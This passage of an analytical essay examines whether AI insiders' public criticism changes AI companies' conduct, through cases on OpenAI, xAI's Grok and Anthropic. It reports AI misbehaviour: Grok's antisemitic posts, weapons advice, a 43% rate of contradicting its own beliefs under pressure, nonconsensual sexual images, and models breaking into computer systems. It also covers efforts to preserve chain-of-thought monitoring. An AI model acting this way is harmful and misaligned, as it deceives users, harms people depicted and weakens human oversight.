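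Soares thought the statement played down the danger. He wrote that if experts disagreed about whether a bridge had a small or a large chance of collapsing, the authorities would close it, and its engineers would look bad if they began by saying it could greatly improve people's commutes. He also complained that "emerging risks" could mean either today's security failures or the end of humanity. Mowshowitz agreed that the wording was ambiguous but thought this was deliberate and right, because a blunter statement would have attracted fewer signatures.

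Some signatories' comments support him on that point. Gao described "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion". Dean Ball, also of OpenAI, said he didn't know whether or when a slowdown would be necessary, but thought it would be negligent not to have a plan for one. Another OpenAI signatory opposed stopping altogether. They could sign the same text only because it committed them to so little. Nanda, who also signed, had earlier said he would be shocked if more than 50 employees of AI companies publicly asked governments to shut everyone down. The statement doesn't prove him wrong, since the signatories asked for something much milder.

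### Speaking without the facts

Insiders who criticise their own company usually have the facts but may not be free to share them. The signatories of the 2024 letter complained that "broad confidentiality agreements" prevented them from raising concerns with anyone except the companies that might be failing to address them. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted that the signatories called OpenAI reckless but, as a result, offered few details.

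Companies have some good reasons for secrecy. A detailed account of a model's weaknesses could help criminals and competitors as well as regulators. But those reasons apply much more strongly to technical details than to the fact that a company skipped a test. An employee might be able to disclose the skipped test without revealing anything dangerous, though she might still break her contract.

Peer critics have the opposite difficulty, since they are freer to talk but often know little. After the Hugging Face attack, several outside experts thought OpenAI might have crossed the "critical" threshold in its own safety policy, at which it had promised to pause development until it had better controls. OpenAI hadn't confirmed this when Nolan wrote about it, but said it had deactivated and encrypted the unreleased model involved and restricted researchers' access to it. A rival's employee who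 accused OpenAI of breaking its promise would have been guessing at what the model could do and how OpenAI had responded. She could instead have asked OpenAI in public whether the model had crossed the threshold.

### Frightening the public

Warnings can also do harm by frightening people who can't act on them. Forlini (2026) wrote in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* that posts like Coxon's leave the public "unsettled, anxious, and unsure what to do next".

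The software engineer Bryan Cantrill made a more careful version of this complaint in a September 2026 essay that Willison quotes at length. When he was young, Cantrill had caused unjustified panic among people who knew less about technology than he did. He learned that the public trusts experts and that experts must not abuse that trust, especially when raising an alarm. Coxon had mentioned attacks on critical infrastructure and "extinction-level bioweapons" without explaining how AI would bring them about, and he wasn't an expert on either. In another essay, which Nielsen quotes, Cantrill uses "Fool's Expertise" to mean the habit of treating knowledge of AI models as knowledge of everything the models might affect.

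Cantrill's complaint is a serious problem for the premise that insiders know more. An Anthropic researcher may know better than almost anyone how a model behaves in tests, but she may know no more than other educated people about how hard it is to make a biological weapon. The complaint has little force, though, when insiders report things they know first-hand, such as that their company shortened its safety tests.

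Numerical risk estimates add to the confusion. Axios explains that inside an AI company, a 10% chance of catastrophe can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a technology without precedent. Other people hear it as they would a warning from Boeing's head of safety that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. Soares would probably welcome that reaction, since he wants people to treat the danger like any other. But if the researcher means that she has little idea, she should say so, because a confident tone could mislead people as badly as an embarrassed one.

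Soares thinks insiders are far too timid about what they believe, while Cantrill thinks they are far too ready to make claims they can't support. An insider could satisfy both by stating her fears plainly and saying just as plainly which parts she knows and which she is guessing. But that is hard to fit into a social media post, and it is usually the guesses that spread.

### Warnings that double as publicity

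In *Dear AI Companies* (June 2026), the computer scientist Cal Newport is suspicious of companies that warn about their own products, a practice he calls "doom trolling". He imagines Ford publishing a glossy report that its pickup trucks may soon burst into flames, and adding that it can do nothing about this while less cautious carmakers exist. He thinks Anthropic did much the same when it published a report on AI that improves itself beyond human control.

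Newport argues that if the companies believe their products could cause such harm, they are morally obliged to stop at once and do everything they can to stop the others, and that if they don't believe it, they are making millions of people anxious for the benefit of a few shareholders. His New York Times article, *Dear A.I. Companies, the Doom Trolling Needs to Stop*, suggests that warnings could make the technology seem more powerful just before a share offering, or attract engineers who share the same fears. The New Republic's *The AI Giants' Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* points out that the companies issuing these warnings are raising money at historic levels.

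Newport is too quick to dismiss the companies' answer. A company might sincerely believe that AI is dangerous and that less careful rivals would take over the field if it withdrew. That belief is convenient and could be wrong, but holding it isn't lying. One of Newport's readers also objected by comparing AI companies with fossil-fuel companies, which knew in the 1970s that their products posed grave risks and worked hard to hide it. If people blame companies more for admitting a danger than for concealing it, companies will learn to conceal it. Another reader thought the comparison far-fetched, since AI companies seem to use the danger as marketing.

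Newport wants AI companies to behave like ordinary makers of consumer products and to affirm that they do not intend to cause existential damage. A careless company could give this assurance as easily as a careful one.

Some reactions to the warnings also count against the marketing theory. After Coxon's posts, David Sacks, who chairs a council that advises the US president on science and technology, wrote that Anthropic must pause its share offering until someone could investigate the claims, according to The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*. Newport became more hostile. He read the statements by Anthropic staff as an admission that they were building what they believed to be a weapon of mass destruction, and he called for outside intervention against the companies, even though he considers superintelligence a fairy tale. If the warnings were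 meant to reassure investors and quiet critics, they worked badly. But a marketing plan can fail, and employees who post on their own account may not be following one.

### Do companies warn in order to get helpful rules?

Sacks had earlier accused Anthropic of using fear to achieve "regulatory capture", according to Newport's article. The term usually describes a regulator that has come to serve the industry it is supposed to control. The worry here is that established companies will use public fear to win rules that newcomers can't afford to follow.

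Which companies a regulation hurts most depends largely on its design. A licence that costs every applicant the same amount hurts small companies most. The signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" want governments to be able to limit the pace of the most advanced AI research, which would restrain the leading companies first and give their competitors time to catch up. The leaders might still help to design the limit to suit themselves, so outsiders have a reason to watch the details, given that OpenAI helped with the wording.

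A dispute in the same week shows how closely safety arguments can follow commercial interests. On 24 July 2026, according to Willison, 235 companies in and around the AI industry, including Nvidia and Amazon, published a letter in favour of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They argued that relying only on closed models isn't safe, and they defended distillation as a legitimate technique. Anthropic didn't sign, and three days later it warned that people could misuse models for cyberattacks or biological attacks. It called for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation but denied ever wanting to ban open-weight models.

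Anthropic sells access to closed models that competitors might distil, and Nvidia sells chips to people who run open ones. Each company made a safety argument that suited its business. Readers can't settle the matter by asking who benefits, because everyone involved does. They can reasonably ask for better evidence when a company stands to gain from being believed, and listen more closely when it argues for something that would cost it money.

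### From "should speak" to "should be made to speak"

Even if worried insiders ought to speak out, it doesn't follow that anyone should make them. Much of the value of a criticism comes from showing listeners what the speaker really thinks, and criticism made under pressure may not show that.

Suppose a company has 100 researchers, 30 of whom think one of its practices is unsafe. If speaking out is voluntary and requires personal sacrifice, perhaps ten of the 30 do it and none of the other 70 do. Listeners can be confident that each critic means what she says. But 20 worried people stay silent, and the ten critics make sacrifices for a benefit that everyone shares.

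If colleagues shun anyone who won't sign a critical statement, 28 of the 30 worried researchers might sign, along with 35 of the 70 who aren't worried. The statement would then have 63 names, more than twice the number of people who believe it. A signatory picked at random would have only a 44% chance (28 out of 63) of really being worried, compared with 30% for a researcher picked at random. These numbers are invented, and milder pressure would do less damage, but a signature is informative only to the extent that worried people are more likely to sign than unworried ones.

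A critic raised this danger in reply to Bagiński and Buteau, arguing that the only reason people don't exaggerate their fears under peer pressure now is that the proposed norm doesn't exist yet. Another reader called the proposal a threat. Bagiński and Buteau answered that they never meant to make anyone support something they don't believe, and that withholding respect isn't a threat.

This answer is only partly convincing. The advice does apply only to people who privately favour a ban, which excludes someone like Barak. But outsiders can't see private opinions, so until Barak explained himself, someone following the advice could have mistaken his disagreement for cowardice. An employee tired of such suspicion can end it most easily by saying what those who suspect them want to hear.

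It would be fairer to expect insiders to state their opinion whatever it is, and to expect others to respect an honest "I don't think this practice is dangerous" as much as a warning. Insiders would then gain nothing by pretending to be worried, at least with people who followed this rule. An employer might still reward the reassuring answer. This is one reason Bagiński and Buteau also want employees to press their companies to promise not to retaliate, and to say publicly if the companies refuse.

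Another option is to make speaking out less risky instead of penalising silence. "Pacing the Frontier" did this by letting people sign together and, if they wished, anonymously. But a signature that carries little risk is weaker evidence of how strongly the signatory feels. A thousand such signatures are good evidence that mild concern is widespread, but they don't show how many of the signatories would risk their jobs over it.

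Pressuring insiders to speak does less harm when they have to report facts that others can check. Listeners can't tell whether a researcher is alarmed if someone has made her say so. But if she has to say whether her company finished its planned safety tests before a release, an evaluator or a regulator can compare her answer with the records, and her willingness to give it matters little. These are also the facts that confidentiality agreements are most likely to cover, so a norm that demanded them would often require employees to break their contracts.

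## Has public criticism changed what AI companies do?

AI companies have sometimes changed a practice after public criticism. Four disputes between 2024 and 2026 are documented well enough to compare what the critics wanted with what the company did next. In each case the company was also under other pressure, so the order of events alone is weak evidence that criticism caused the company's response.

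### OpenAI's exit agreements, 2024

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it. The journalist Kelsey Piper revealed the terms in Vox on 17 May. According to her report, which Willison quotes, the promise lasted for life, and even acknowledging that it existed broke it. Anyone who refused to sign or later broke the promise could lose all their vested equity (shares they had already earned), which was probably worth millions of dollars.

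Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at OpenAI, had refused to sign. He quit in April because he no longer trusted the company to act responsibly if it built artificial general intelligence. TIME reports that he believed he was giving up millions of dollars. William Saunders, a safety researcher who had resigned in February, signed so that he could still sell his shares.

The day after Piper's article, Altman posted that OpenAI had never enforced the provision and that he hadn't known about it, Getahun reports in *Sam Altman addresses 'potential equity cancellation' in OpenAI exit agreements*. In the same post, reproduced in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, he called this one of the few times he had been "genuinely embarrassed" running OpenAI. Four days later Vox published company documents that made his account harder to believe.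 One of them, from April 2023, showed that he had signed the incorporation papers of the holding company that handles OpenAI's equity, Business Insider reports. An executive can sign such papers without reading every page, but Altman could no longer easily blame the provision on someone else.

OpenAI then took less than three weeks to back down. It said it would not take equity from former employees who criticised it, and promised to remove the clause from its standard exit papers. By early June it had told Saunders that it did not intend to enforce his agreement.

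Public criticism probably deserves much of the credit, but Kokotajlo's refusal in April was not enough to change the policy. OpenAI changed it only after the press published the terms. The company was also losing senior people. Its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, had just left, as had Jan Leike, a senior safety researcher who said that safety culture had taken a "backseat" to new products. And the clause put the shares of OpenAI's own staff at risk. Start-up employees accept lower salaries in return for shares that may become valuable, as Business Insider explains, so a company that might take the shares back will find it harder to hire. A Californian employment lawyer told Vox that the threat was "egregious and unusual", which suggests that OpenAI may also have faced a risk of lawsuits.

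OpenAI gave up little by backing down. If Altman was right that the company had never used the power, it gave up only a threat. Saunders wasn't sure it had given up even that, and told TIME he might never get access to shares worth millions because he had given an interview. The confidentiality agreements also remained, and OpenAI cited its rules on sensitive information when it dismissed three employees in 2026.

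In their open letter that June, Saunders, Kokotajlo and the other signatories asked for much more. They wanted the leading companies to give up non-disparagement agreements, create channels for employees to take concerns to boards, regulators and watchdog groups, and promise not to retaliate against anyone who went public after those channels had failed. Joshua Achiam, a research scientist at OpenAI, objected that safety work depends on people trusting their colleagues to keep confidences, and he called the letter "a massive crack in that foundation". OpenAI replied that it agreed "rigorous debate is crucial", a much vaguer response than its answer about the equity.

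### Grok 4's missing system card, 2025

xAI launched Grok 4 on 9 July 2025, one day after an earlier version of its chatbot had posted antisemitic remarks on X and called itself "MechaHitler". Musk described the new model as "post-graduate, Ph.D. level in everything" during an hour-long demonstration that never mentioned the posts, according to Axios' *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"* (2025). He had dealt with them separately earlier that day, saying that Grok had been "too eager to please".

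Marks and Barak wanted to know what testing xAI had done. Barak wrote that he had been reluctant to comment because he worked for a competitor. He said Grok offered advice on chemical weapons, drugs and suicide methods, and that he couldn't tell whether xAI had given it any safety training. He added that even the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 at least sometimes needed a jailbreak before it would give such advice. Both men's posts appear in Al-Sibai's *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Horrified*.

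Marks conceded that Google and OpenAI "have issues" too. Nolan points out that both had recently released models before publishing the system cards. But Marks argued that they at least tested their models before release and documented the results, and that xAI did not. His concession showed that the norm of publishing a system card at release was already weak, so a company that skipped its card could hope people would assume the card was just late.

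Marks may have been wrong to say that xAI did no tests. Dan Hendrycks, who advises the company on safety, said it had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities, though he gave no results. Nobody outside xAI could verify this, and the company did not answer Nolan's questions about whether a card existed.

xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) carries the date 20 August, six weeks after the launch. It is short, but some of what xAI disclosed was unflattering:

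- xAI sent the model thousands of harmful requests in six languages and had another model grade the replies. Grok 4 answered almost none of them, and only about 1% when the testers added a jailbreak.
- On a test of malicious tasks that take several steps and the use of software tools, the model complied 14% of the time.
- In a test of honesty under pressure, it contradicted its own beliefs in 43% of cases.
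- With its safeguards removed, it scored between 60% and 71% on questions about solving problems in virology experiments, where human experts score 22%. xAI called biology its area of highest concern and said it had added filters against biological and chemical weapons.

A rival's researcher could use this to question why a model that lies so often under pressure was ready for release, or to try to get past the filters. In July there was nothing to read, so she could only have criticized that.

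But the card doesn't answer Marks's question. xAI reports results for the versions "now available to our customers" and doesn't date its tests, so readers still can't tell what it checked before 9 July. The card also has nothing about the antisemitic posts and no test of the emotional dependence that worried Barak.

Many of the safeguards depend on the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that a developer gives the model before each conversation. Such safeguards deserve some suspicion in xAI's case. Willison (2025) notes that xAI blamed the antisemitic posts on instructions that did not appear in its published prompts, including one telling Grok not to fear offending "people who are politically correct". He quotes Ian Bicking's reply that nobody could push other companies' models into racism with such a small change. If Bicking was right, the weakness lay in how xAI had trained the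 model, and better instructions would hide it without fixing it.

Still, xAI kept publishing cards. Its *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) followed in September and describes tests done before release. The *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) came out in November and the *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) the next April. This was a change of habit, since xAI had also released earlier versions of Grok without public safety reports.

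It is hard to say how much of it was due to Barak and Marks. xAI was trying to sell Grok 4 to businesses, and Willison thought the company's blunders would cost it the trust of software developers. The European Union's rules for general-purpose AI models had started to apply on 2 August, and xAI mentions its EU customers in the card. California passed SB 53 in September, too late to have required the first card, but the law could explain many of the later ones. In its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), published that December, xAI says that the document complies with the Californian law. Judging by the dates, I think critics deserve some credit for the first card and legislators deserve most of the credit for the later ones.

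The contents of model cards have also drifted. A company can publish a card to satisfy the people who demand one and still decide what the card is for. In its card for Grok 4.5, xAI writes that the main purpose is "to detail the capabilities" of the model and show where it is most useful. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) starts with coding, although it includes safety results, some of which xAI corrected five days after publication.

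### Grok's images of real people, 2026

In late December 2025, users of X found they could tag Grok in a public post and ask it to alter somebody's photograph. Early requests were mostly jokes about swimwear, and Musk reposted some AI-generated images of public figures, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's xAI in Crisis as More People Speak Out*. Users were soon using Grok to undress women in photographs without their consent, and sometimes children. xAI had said nothing for days when Ars Technica's *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids* (2026) appeared on 2 January. The only "apology" was one that Grok had generated at a user's request, which did not commit the company to anything.

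The estimates of scale are rough. Salvaggio (2026), in *Why Musk is Culpable in Grok's Undressing Disaster*, cites an analysis that put the rate at about 6,700 images an hour. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaigning nonprofit, estimated that Grok had produced three million explicit images. Producing that many at 6,700 an hour would take almost 19 days, so the two figures are at least compatible. But the hourly rate may describe a peak. Bloomberg Law's *Grok's Sexualized Images Test the Limits of AI Oversight* (2026) reports that people used Grok this way thousands of times an hour at the trend's height, counting only Grok's public replies.

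The Center also estimated that 23,000 of the images appeared to show children, according to The Washington Post's *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*. That number depends on guessing ages from pictures, and because these images make up less than 1% of the total, even a small error rate in sorting them could change it considerably. The basic complaint would still hold if the Center's main estimate were far too high, since a tenth of it would be 300,000 images.

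If peer criticism or commercial pressure restrains careless developers, it should have appeared in this case, because other companies had little reason to fear that the public would side with xAI. Yet *The latest on Grok's gross AI deepfakes problem* reports that leading xAI investors said nothing when The Atlantic asked them for comment. Nvidia, Oracle, AMD, Apple and Google, which provide infrastructure to xAI, also kept quiet, though Google competes with xAI through its own Gemini models. Some researchers at other developers may have objected individually, but none of their complaints seems to have been nearly as prominent as Barak's and Marks's six months earlier.

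Meanwhile, xAI announced on 6 January that it had raised $20 billion, according to *Investors are pouring money into Elon Musk’s xAI* (Hinchliffe, 2026). The investors had presumably agreed to invest before the worst of the scandal, but xAI still went ahead with the announcement. Charlie Warzel discussed his Atlantic article on PBS, where the interviewer summed up his argument that if there is no red line around this, there is no red line at all.

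Governments were more willing to act. *The Grok Nudify Controversy* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, describes what happened. On 9 January, Grok began telling users that only paying subscribers could generate images, though subscribers could still use it to digitally undress women. That weekend, Indonesia and Malaysia restricted access to Grok until xAI added effective safeguards. Ofcom, the British media regulator, and California's attorney general opened investigations, and the European Commission condemned the chatbot.

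Musk called the campaign against the images an "excuse for censorship", though X had already accepted the norm that critics were asking him to follow. According to Lawfare, X's rules banned sexual images of people who had not consented, including computer-generated ones. X had also joined StopNCII, a voluntary scheme in which people register a digital fingerprint of an intimate image so that participating companies can block copies.

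xAI did make some changes. It told Canada's privacy commissioner that it had stopped users from prompting Grok to alter clothing in photographs and had added checks to find offending images. Researchers who spoke to WIRED thought the new filters had reduced "undressing", and fewer such images were appearing on X, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*.

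However, in mid-2026 WIRED still found dozens of sexualised images and videos of real women on Grok's website. ChatGPT, Meta AI and Claude refused WIRED's prompts, while Gemini refused one and produced an image for another. xAI and X did not answer WIRED's questions, but they removed the material soon afterwards. That is a small success for public scrutiny, and it depended on a journalist finding the links.

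The Canadian commissioner concluded that xAI had broken privacy law by launching the tool without proper safeguards, and that it still hadn't shown that its new safeguards worked. There were also lawsuits, including a class action in California and one from Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children. In May, SpaceX told potential investors that it had set aside $530 million for legal liabilities related to Grok. That is much larger than any penalty other AI companies imposed.

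xAI introduced the paywall a day before Indonesia and Malaysia acted, so public anger alone may have prompted it. The paywall may also have brought in some subscribers. xAI took the stronger measures while several governments were investigating. It had good reason to resist those measures, because it marketed Grok as less restrained than its competitors and offered a "Spicy" mode.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation, 2026

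Coxon left Anthropic on 8 September 2026, after four months. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had nothing to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation" because he left two months before his shares would have vested, though he still owned shares in OpenAI.

Unlike the earlier critics, he did not accuse his employer of any specific carelessness. He told Axios he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but he expected that pressure to race would eventually force companies to "cut corners". Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, quotes his view that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He thought Anthropic's staff understood the danger but raced anyway because they expected everyone else to be less responsible. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher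 quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, stresses that he called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure on it, but never fake.

His demands were less clear. Fortune (2026) complained that he appealed mainly to fellow researchers and gave the public little to do. But his full thread, which Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* translates into Turkish, contains some proposals. He thought that warnings such as the Hugging Face attack had made it more feasible for American developers to agree on a pace. He said that preventing a global race might require greater sacrifices, such as a temporary ban on improving what models can do. Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, citing a Wall Street Journal report, says he believed no company could build artificial general intelligence responsibly without government intervention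 or a coordinated slowdown. Anthropic could not have met these demands alone.

The public support he got from people still at Anthropic was unusual. Hubinger endorsed the warning but said he believed Anthropic was "trying its best". Marks, who had accused xAI of recklessness the year before, now criticized AI developers more broadly, including his own employer. Posting in a personal capacity, he wrote that developers keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors, and that researchers have no reliable way to align their systems. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) also quotes his remark that concern tends to rise with seniority.

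Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI immediately answered the Associated Press, according to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). Both companies had already paused some of their tests that summer, after their models broke into real computer systems. Anthropic had also recently promised to put safety ahead of speed when the two conflict. Nolan reports that OpenAI began training a much more powerful model on 28 August.

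Amodei published his essay on slowing AI development on 12 September. *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts* (Seul, Kully and Serafino, 2026) treats that date as the start of a new phase in the debate. On 15 October Anthropic wrote to California's governor that officials should be able to ask a court to block a model that poses a serious risk. CNA's *Anthropic tells California governor courts should be able to block risky AI models* notes that this echoed the company's earlier proposals. In the same letter Anthropic opposed requiring developers to build "kill switches" that could shut down an entire model.

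Anthropic later took its most expensive step when it postponed pretraining (the first and longest stage of training) for its next advanced model from November to January. The delay was at least six weeks, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), and Anthropic meant to use it to protect the model better against theft and improve its alignment. Dozens of technical staff had moved to safety and security work, and more than 100 others were due to join them. Anthropic also planned to try waiting 14 days before using a newly trained model to help improve future ones. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

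A six-week delay is a substantial setback for a company in a race, but little evidence connects it to Coxon. He had resigned almost three months before Amodei's proposals of 30 November, and Anthropic had plenty of other reasons to be careful, including its own models' break-ins and the July statement by more than a thousand insiders. It was also preparing to sell shares, and Nolan notes that companies must disclose serious risks in the prospectus. Amodei denied that a security incident had caused the delay. Fortune counted Coxon's departure as at least the fifth notable safety-motivated exit or mass statement from frontier developers since 2023, so he may have added to pressure that had been building for years.

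Criticism had a more traceable effect in a narrower dispute that autumn, when Anthropic named the criticism and said what it would change in response. Someone had leaked a draft federal bill that the company had shared with a few congressional offices, and critics complained that it would override too much state law. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, publicly defended the draft but agreed to make it clearer that states could still set standards for independent evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut down a model. Mowshowitz was not satisfied (*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*).

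The broader argument about whether Anthropic lives up to its warnings drew a reply but no such concession. Nathan Calvin, an advocate for AI regulation, listed conduct he thought was at odds with the company's words, including computing deals worth $500 billion and a new safety policy that dropped its commitment to slow down or stop on its own. Amodei responded with sacrifices Anthropic had made for safety, such as supporting SB 53 and delaying its Mythos model. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, praised Amodei for replying at length. Calvin and Amodei both cited real decisions, but outsiders have no agreed way to weigh them against each other.

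### Why some criticism worked better

The cases differ in what the critics asked for and what power they had:

| Dispute | Was the demand cheap and checkable? | Did the company need the critics' goodwill? | Was a regulator behind them? | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's exit agreements | Cheap, and leavers could read the new papers | Yes, it had to keep and recruit staff | No regulator had acted publicly | Retreat within three weeks |
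| Grok 4's system card | Fairly cheap, and anyone could see whether a card existed | Only indirectly, through business customers | EU rules applied, and California's came later | A card after six weeks |
| Grok's images | Costly for a product sold as permissive, and only partly checkable | Very little | Yes, in several countries | Partial limits, with failures months later |
| Coxon's resignation | Very costly, and hard to check | Yes, it needed researchers | No, though legislators were debating new rules | Statements, then a delay with several possible causes |

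Companies responded fastest when a demand took little effort to meet and outsiders could see whether they had met it. They had much more room to choose their own response when critics wanted a safer product or a slower race. Barak's complaints about xAI are a useful comparison because in the same week he criticized both its missing model card and the emotional dependence its companion feature might encourage. xAI published the card but did not use it to address his worry about dependence. It might have changed the companion feature without announcing it.

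Goodwill seems to matter most when the critics are people the company can't easily replace. OpenAI depended on employees who had just learned that it could threaten their savings. Musk didn't similarly need the approval of Barak or the women in Grok's pictures. In the model by Askell and colleagues, criticism makes carelessness less profitable only if somebody then withholds money, labour or business. During the image scandal, xAI's investors and suppliers gave no public sign of doing so.

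Involving a regulator doesn't guarantee a good result either. Several regulators pursued xAI over the images, yet the problem persisted for months. But this was the hardest demand to enforce against an unwilling company. Regulators may get harder cases than critics do, so the table doesn't show that they achieve less.

Four selected cases cannot establish that criticism caused any of these changes. All four attracted heavy press coverage, which probably made a response more likely, and the conditions in the table overlap too much to separate their effects. Testing whether criticism caused changes would require a list of complaints compiled before anyone knew how the companies would respond, including complaints about similar practices at different companies.

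The public record also leaves out some successes and failures. If a researcher privately persuades a rival company to delay a release, neither company has much reason to announce it, and reporters have no story when a public complaint gets no reaction. Including the private successes would make criticism look more effective than it does here, while including the ignored complaints would make it look less effective. Ignored complaints are probably far more common, since posting one takes a few minutes, but nobody appears to have counted either.

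## What happens to insiders who speak, and what protects them?

Insiders who complain can lose their jobs, lose shares worth a fortune or be sued, even if their complaint changes nothing. American law protects them against few of these consequences.

### What speaking out can cost

Someone who criticises her own company bears most of the consequences. She can lose her salary and any shares that haven't vested. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo also put nearly $2 million of vested shares at risk when he refused to sign OpenAI's exit papers in 2024. The company loses an employee and perhaps some of its reputation, which it can usually withstand.

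An insider who reveals secrets may also be sued for breach of contract or theft of trade secrets. In July 2026 Apple sued two former employees, Tang Tan and Chang Liu, along with OpenAI, over hardware secrets, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI countersues Apple for stealing trade secrets*. All three deny the allegations, and the case isn't about safety. An AI company might hesitate to sue a safety critic, because a trial would publicise her warning. But she can't rely on that, and she would have much less money for lawyers than the company.

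Damage to careers is harder to measure. Jan Leike publicly criticised OpenAI's safety culture when he left in May 2024, and he joined Anthropic the same month. But Leike was a well-known researcher whom rivals would have wanted to hire. Nobody seems to have tracked what happened to less prominent critics, who may have found it harder to get another job.

Someone who criticizes a rival company doesn't usually risk losing her shares or revealing her employer's secrets, but the rival may sue her for defamation. In American law, defamation is roughly the publication of a false statement of fact that damages someone's reputation. Courts generally protect opinions based on true facts that the speaker has disclosed, so Samuel Marks took little legal risk when he called xAI "reckless" for releasing Grok 4 without a system card. His suggestion that xAI had done no safety testing was riskier, because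 it was a factual claim and an adviser to xAI contradicted it. Even so, a court would probably treat xAI as a public figure because of its prominence, and xAI would then have to prove that Marks knew his claim was false or seriously doubted it.

False-advertising claims are mainly a danger to companies. A federal statute, the Lanham Act, lets a business sue over false or misleading statements of fact in a competitor's advertising or promotion without having to prove that the competitor knew they were false. Anthropic would take a legal risk if it told customers in a sales brochure that a rival skipped its safety tests. The same words in a researcher's personal post are less likely to count as advertising, though this is less clear if her company's marketing staff repost them.

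This gives company lawyers a reason to prefer that employees criticise rivals in a personal capacity, as Marks and Barak did. But a rival that wanted to sue over such a post would then have to sue the employee.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI fired the safety researchers Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang on 1 October 2026 (The Free Press Journal, *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*). The fullest account of what led to the firings is Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal report.

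The three were worried about losing a way to monitor AI models. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and people can read this "chain of thought" for signs of misbehaviour. In a 2025 paper led by Balesni and Korbak, the three had argued that companies should preserve it. In the summer of 2026, workers at several companies discussed designs that would let models reason for longer while writing less of it down. Ryan Greenblatt, who was Redwood Research's chief scientist at the time, wrote a proposal asking companies not to build models this way. Balesni circulated it inside OpenAI and then wrote a similar one with colleagues. He says he discussed his version with Greenblatt only after OpenAI had authorised the conversation and he had removed company secrets.

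Korbak was also OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. METR had hired Greenblatt to help read the logs, so Greenblatt had professional reasons to talk to OpenAI's staff while campaigning about how the company should design its models.

On 1 September The Information claimed that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began looking for a leaker. Its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had set their Signal chats with Greenblatt to disappear. A week later OpenAI fired all three in simultaneous meetings.

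These events don't seem to be in dispute, but the two sides disagree about the reasons:

- Korbak says OpenAI told him it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR, and gave no details and nothing in writing. In his post of 8 October, quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that "talking to METR was my job". He thinks the real reason was his months of warnings about monitoring.
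- Balesni says the company told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to mean that it suspected him of leaking, which he denies, and he called the firing "pretextual" according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*.
- Wang says OpenAI accused her of repeatedly accessing an executive's email. By her account, she had asked the company to remove her access almost a year earlier, then opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once.
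- OpenAI says all three broke its rules on sensitive information more than once, and that their mishandling of it went beyond their work with METR. In a statement quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, its research leaders insisted that the decisions "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out".

Greenblatt denies giving confidential information to The Information, and the three researchers say they never shared any outside the company.

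The public can't tell who is right. OpenAI has alleged a "pattern of misconduct" but, as The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* points out, has not publicly described the violations. The company may be protecting its former employees' privacy or the secrets it thinks they exposed, but an employer with a poor excuse for the firings would also prefer to be vague. It is especially unclear what Wang did wrong, because a spokeswoman said the company had no problem with the email access itself.

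The disappearing messages don't help either side's case. Korbak calls them a basic security practice in Silicon Valley, but a leak investigator would understandably find them suspicious. Their deletion may also have destroyed the best evidence that the researchers were innocent. OpenAI says Signal was not an approved app, but that using it was not the only reason for the firings.

The researchers feared that OpenAI would use the case as an excuse to stop working with METR, but in November OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators, including METR. Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the agreements fall short of Altman's September pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees.

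Employees can be afraid to talk even if OpenAI's account is true. They know that three colleagues lost their jobs after talking to outsiders, but not what the three did wrong, so they can't be sure how to avoid the same outcome. Korbak has asked companies to write clear rules on how staff may deal with auditors. Anthropic has done some of this by telling staff to share information with METR except in categories it thinks are especially likely to leak, including "model architectures". This is clearer than what the OpenAI researchers describe. But someone at Anthropic who feared that a new architecture would hide a model's reasoning would apparently have to keep the details from METR.

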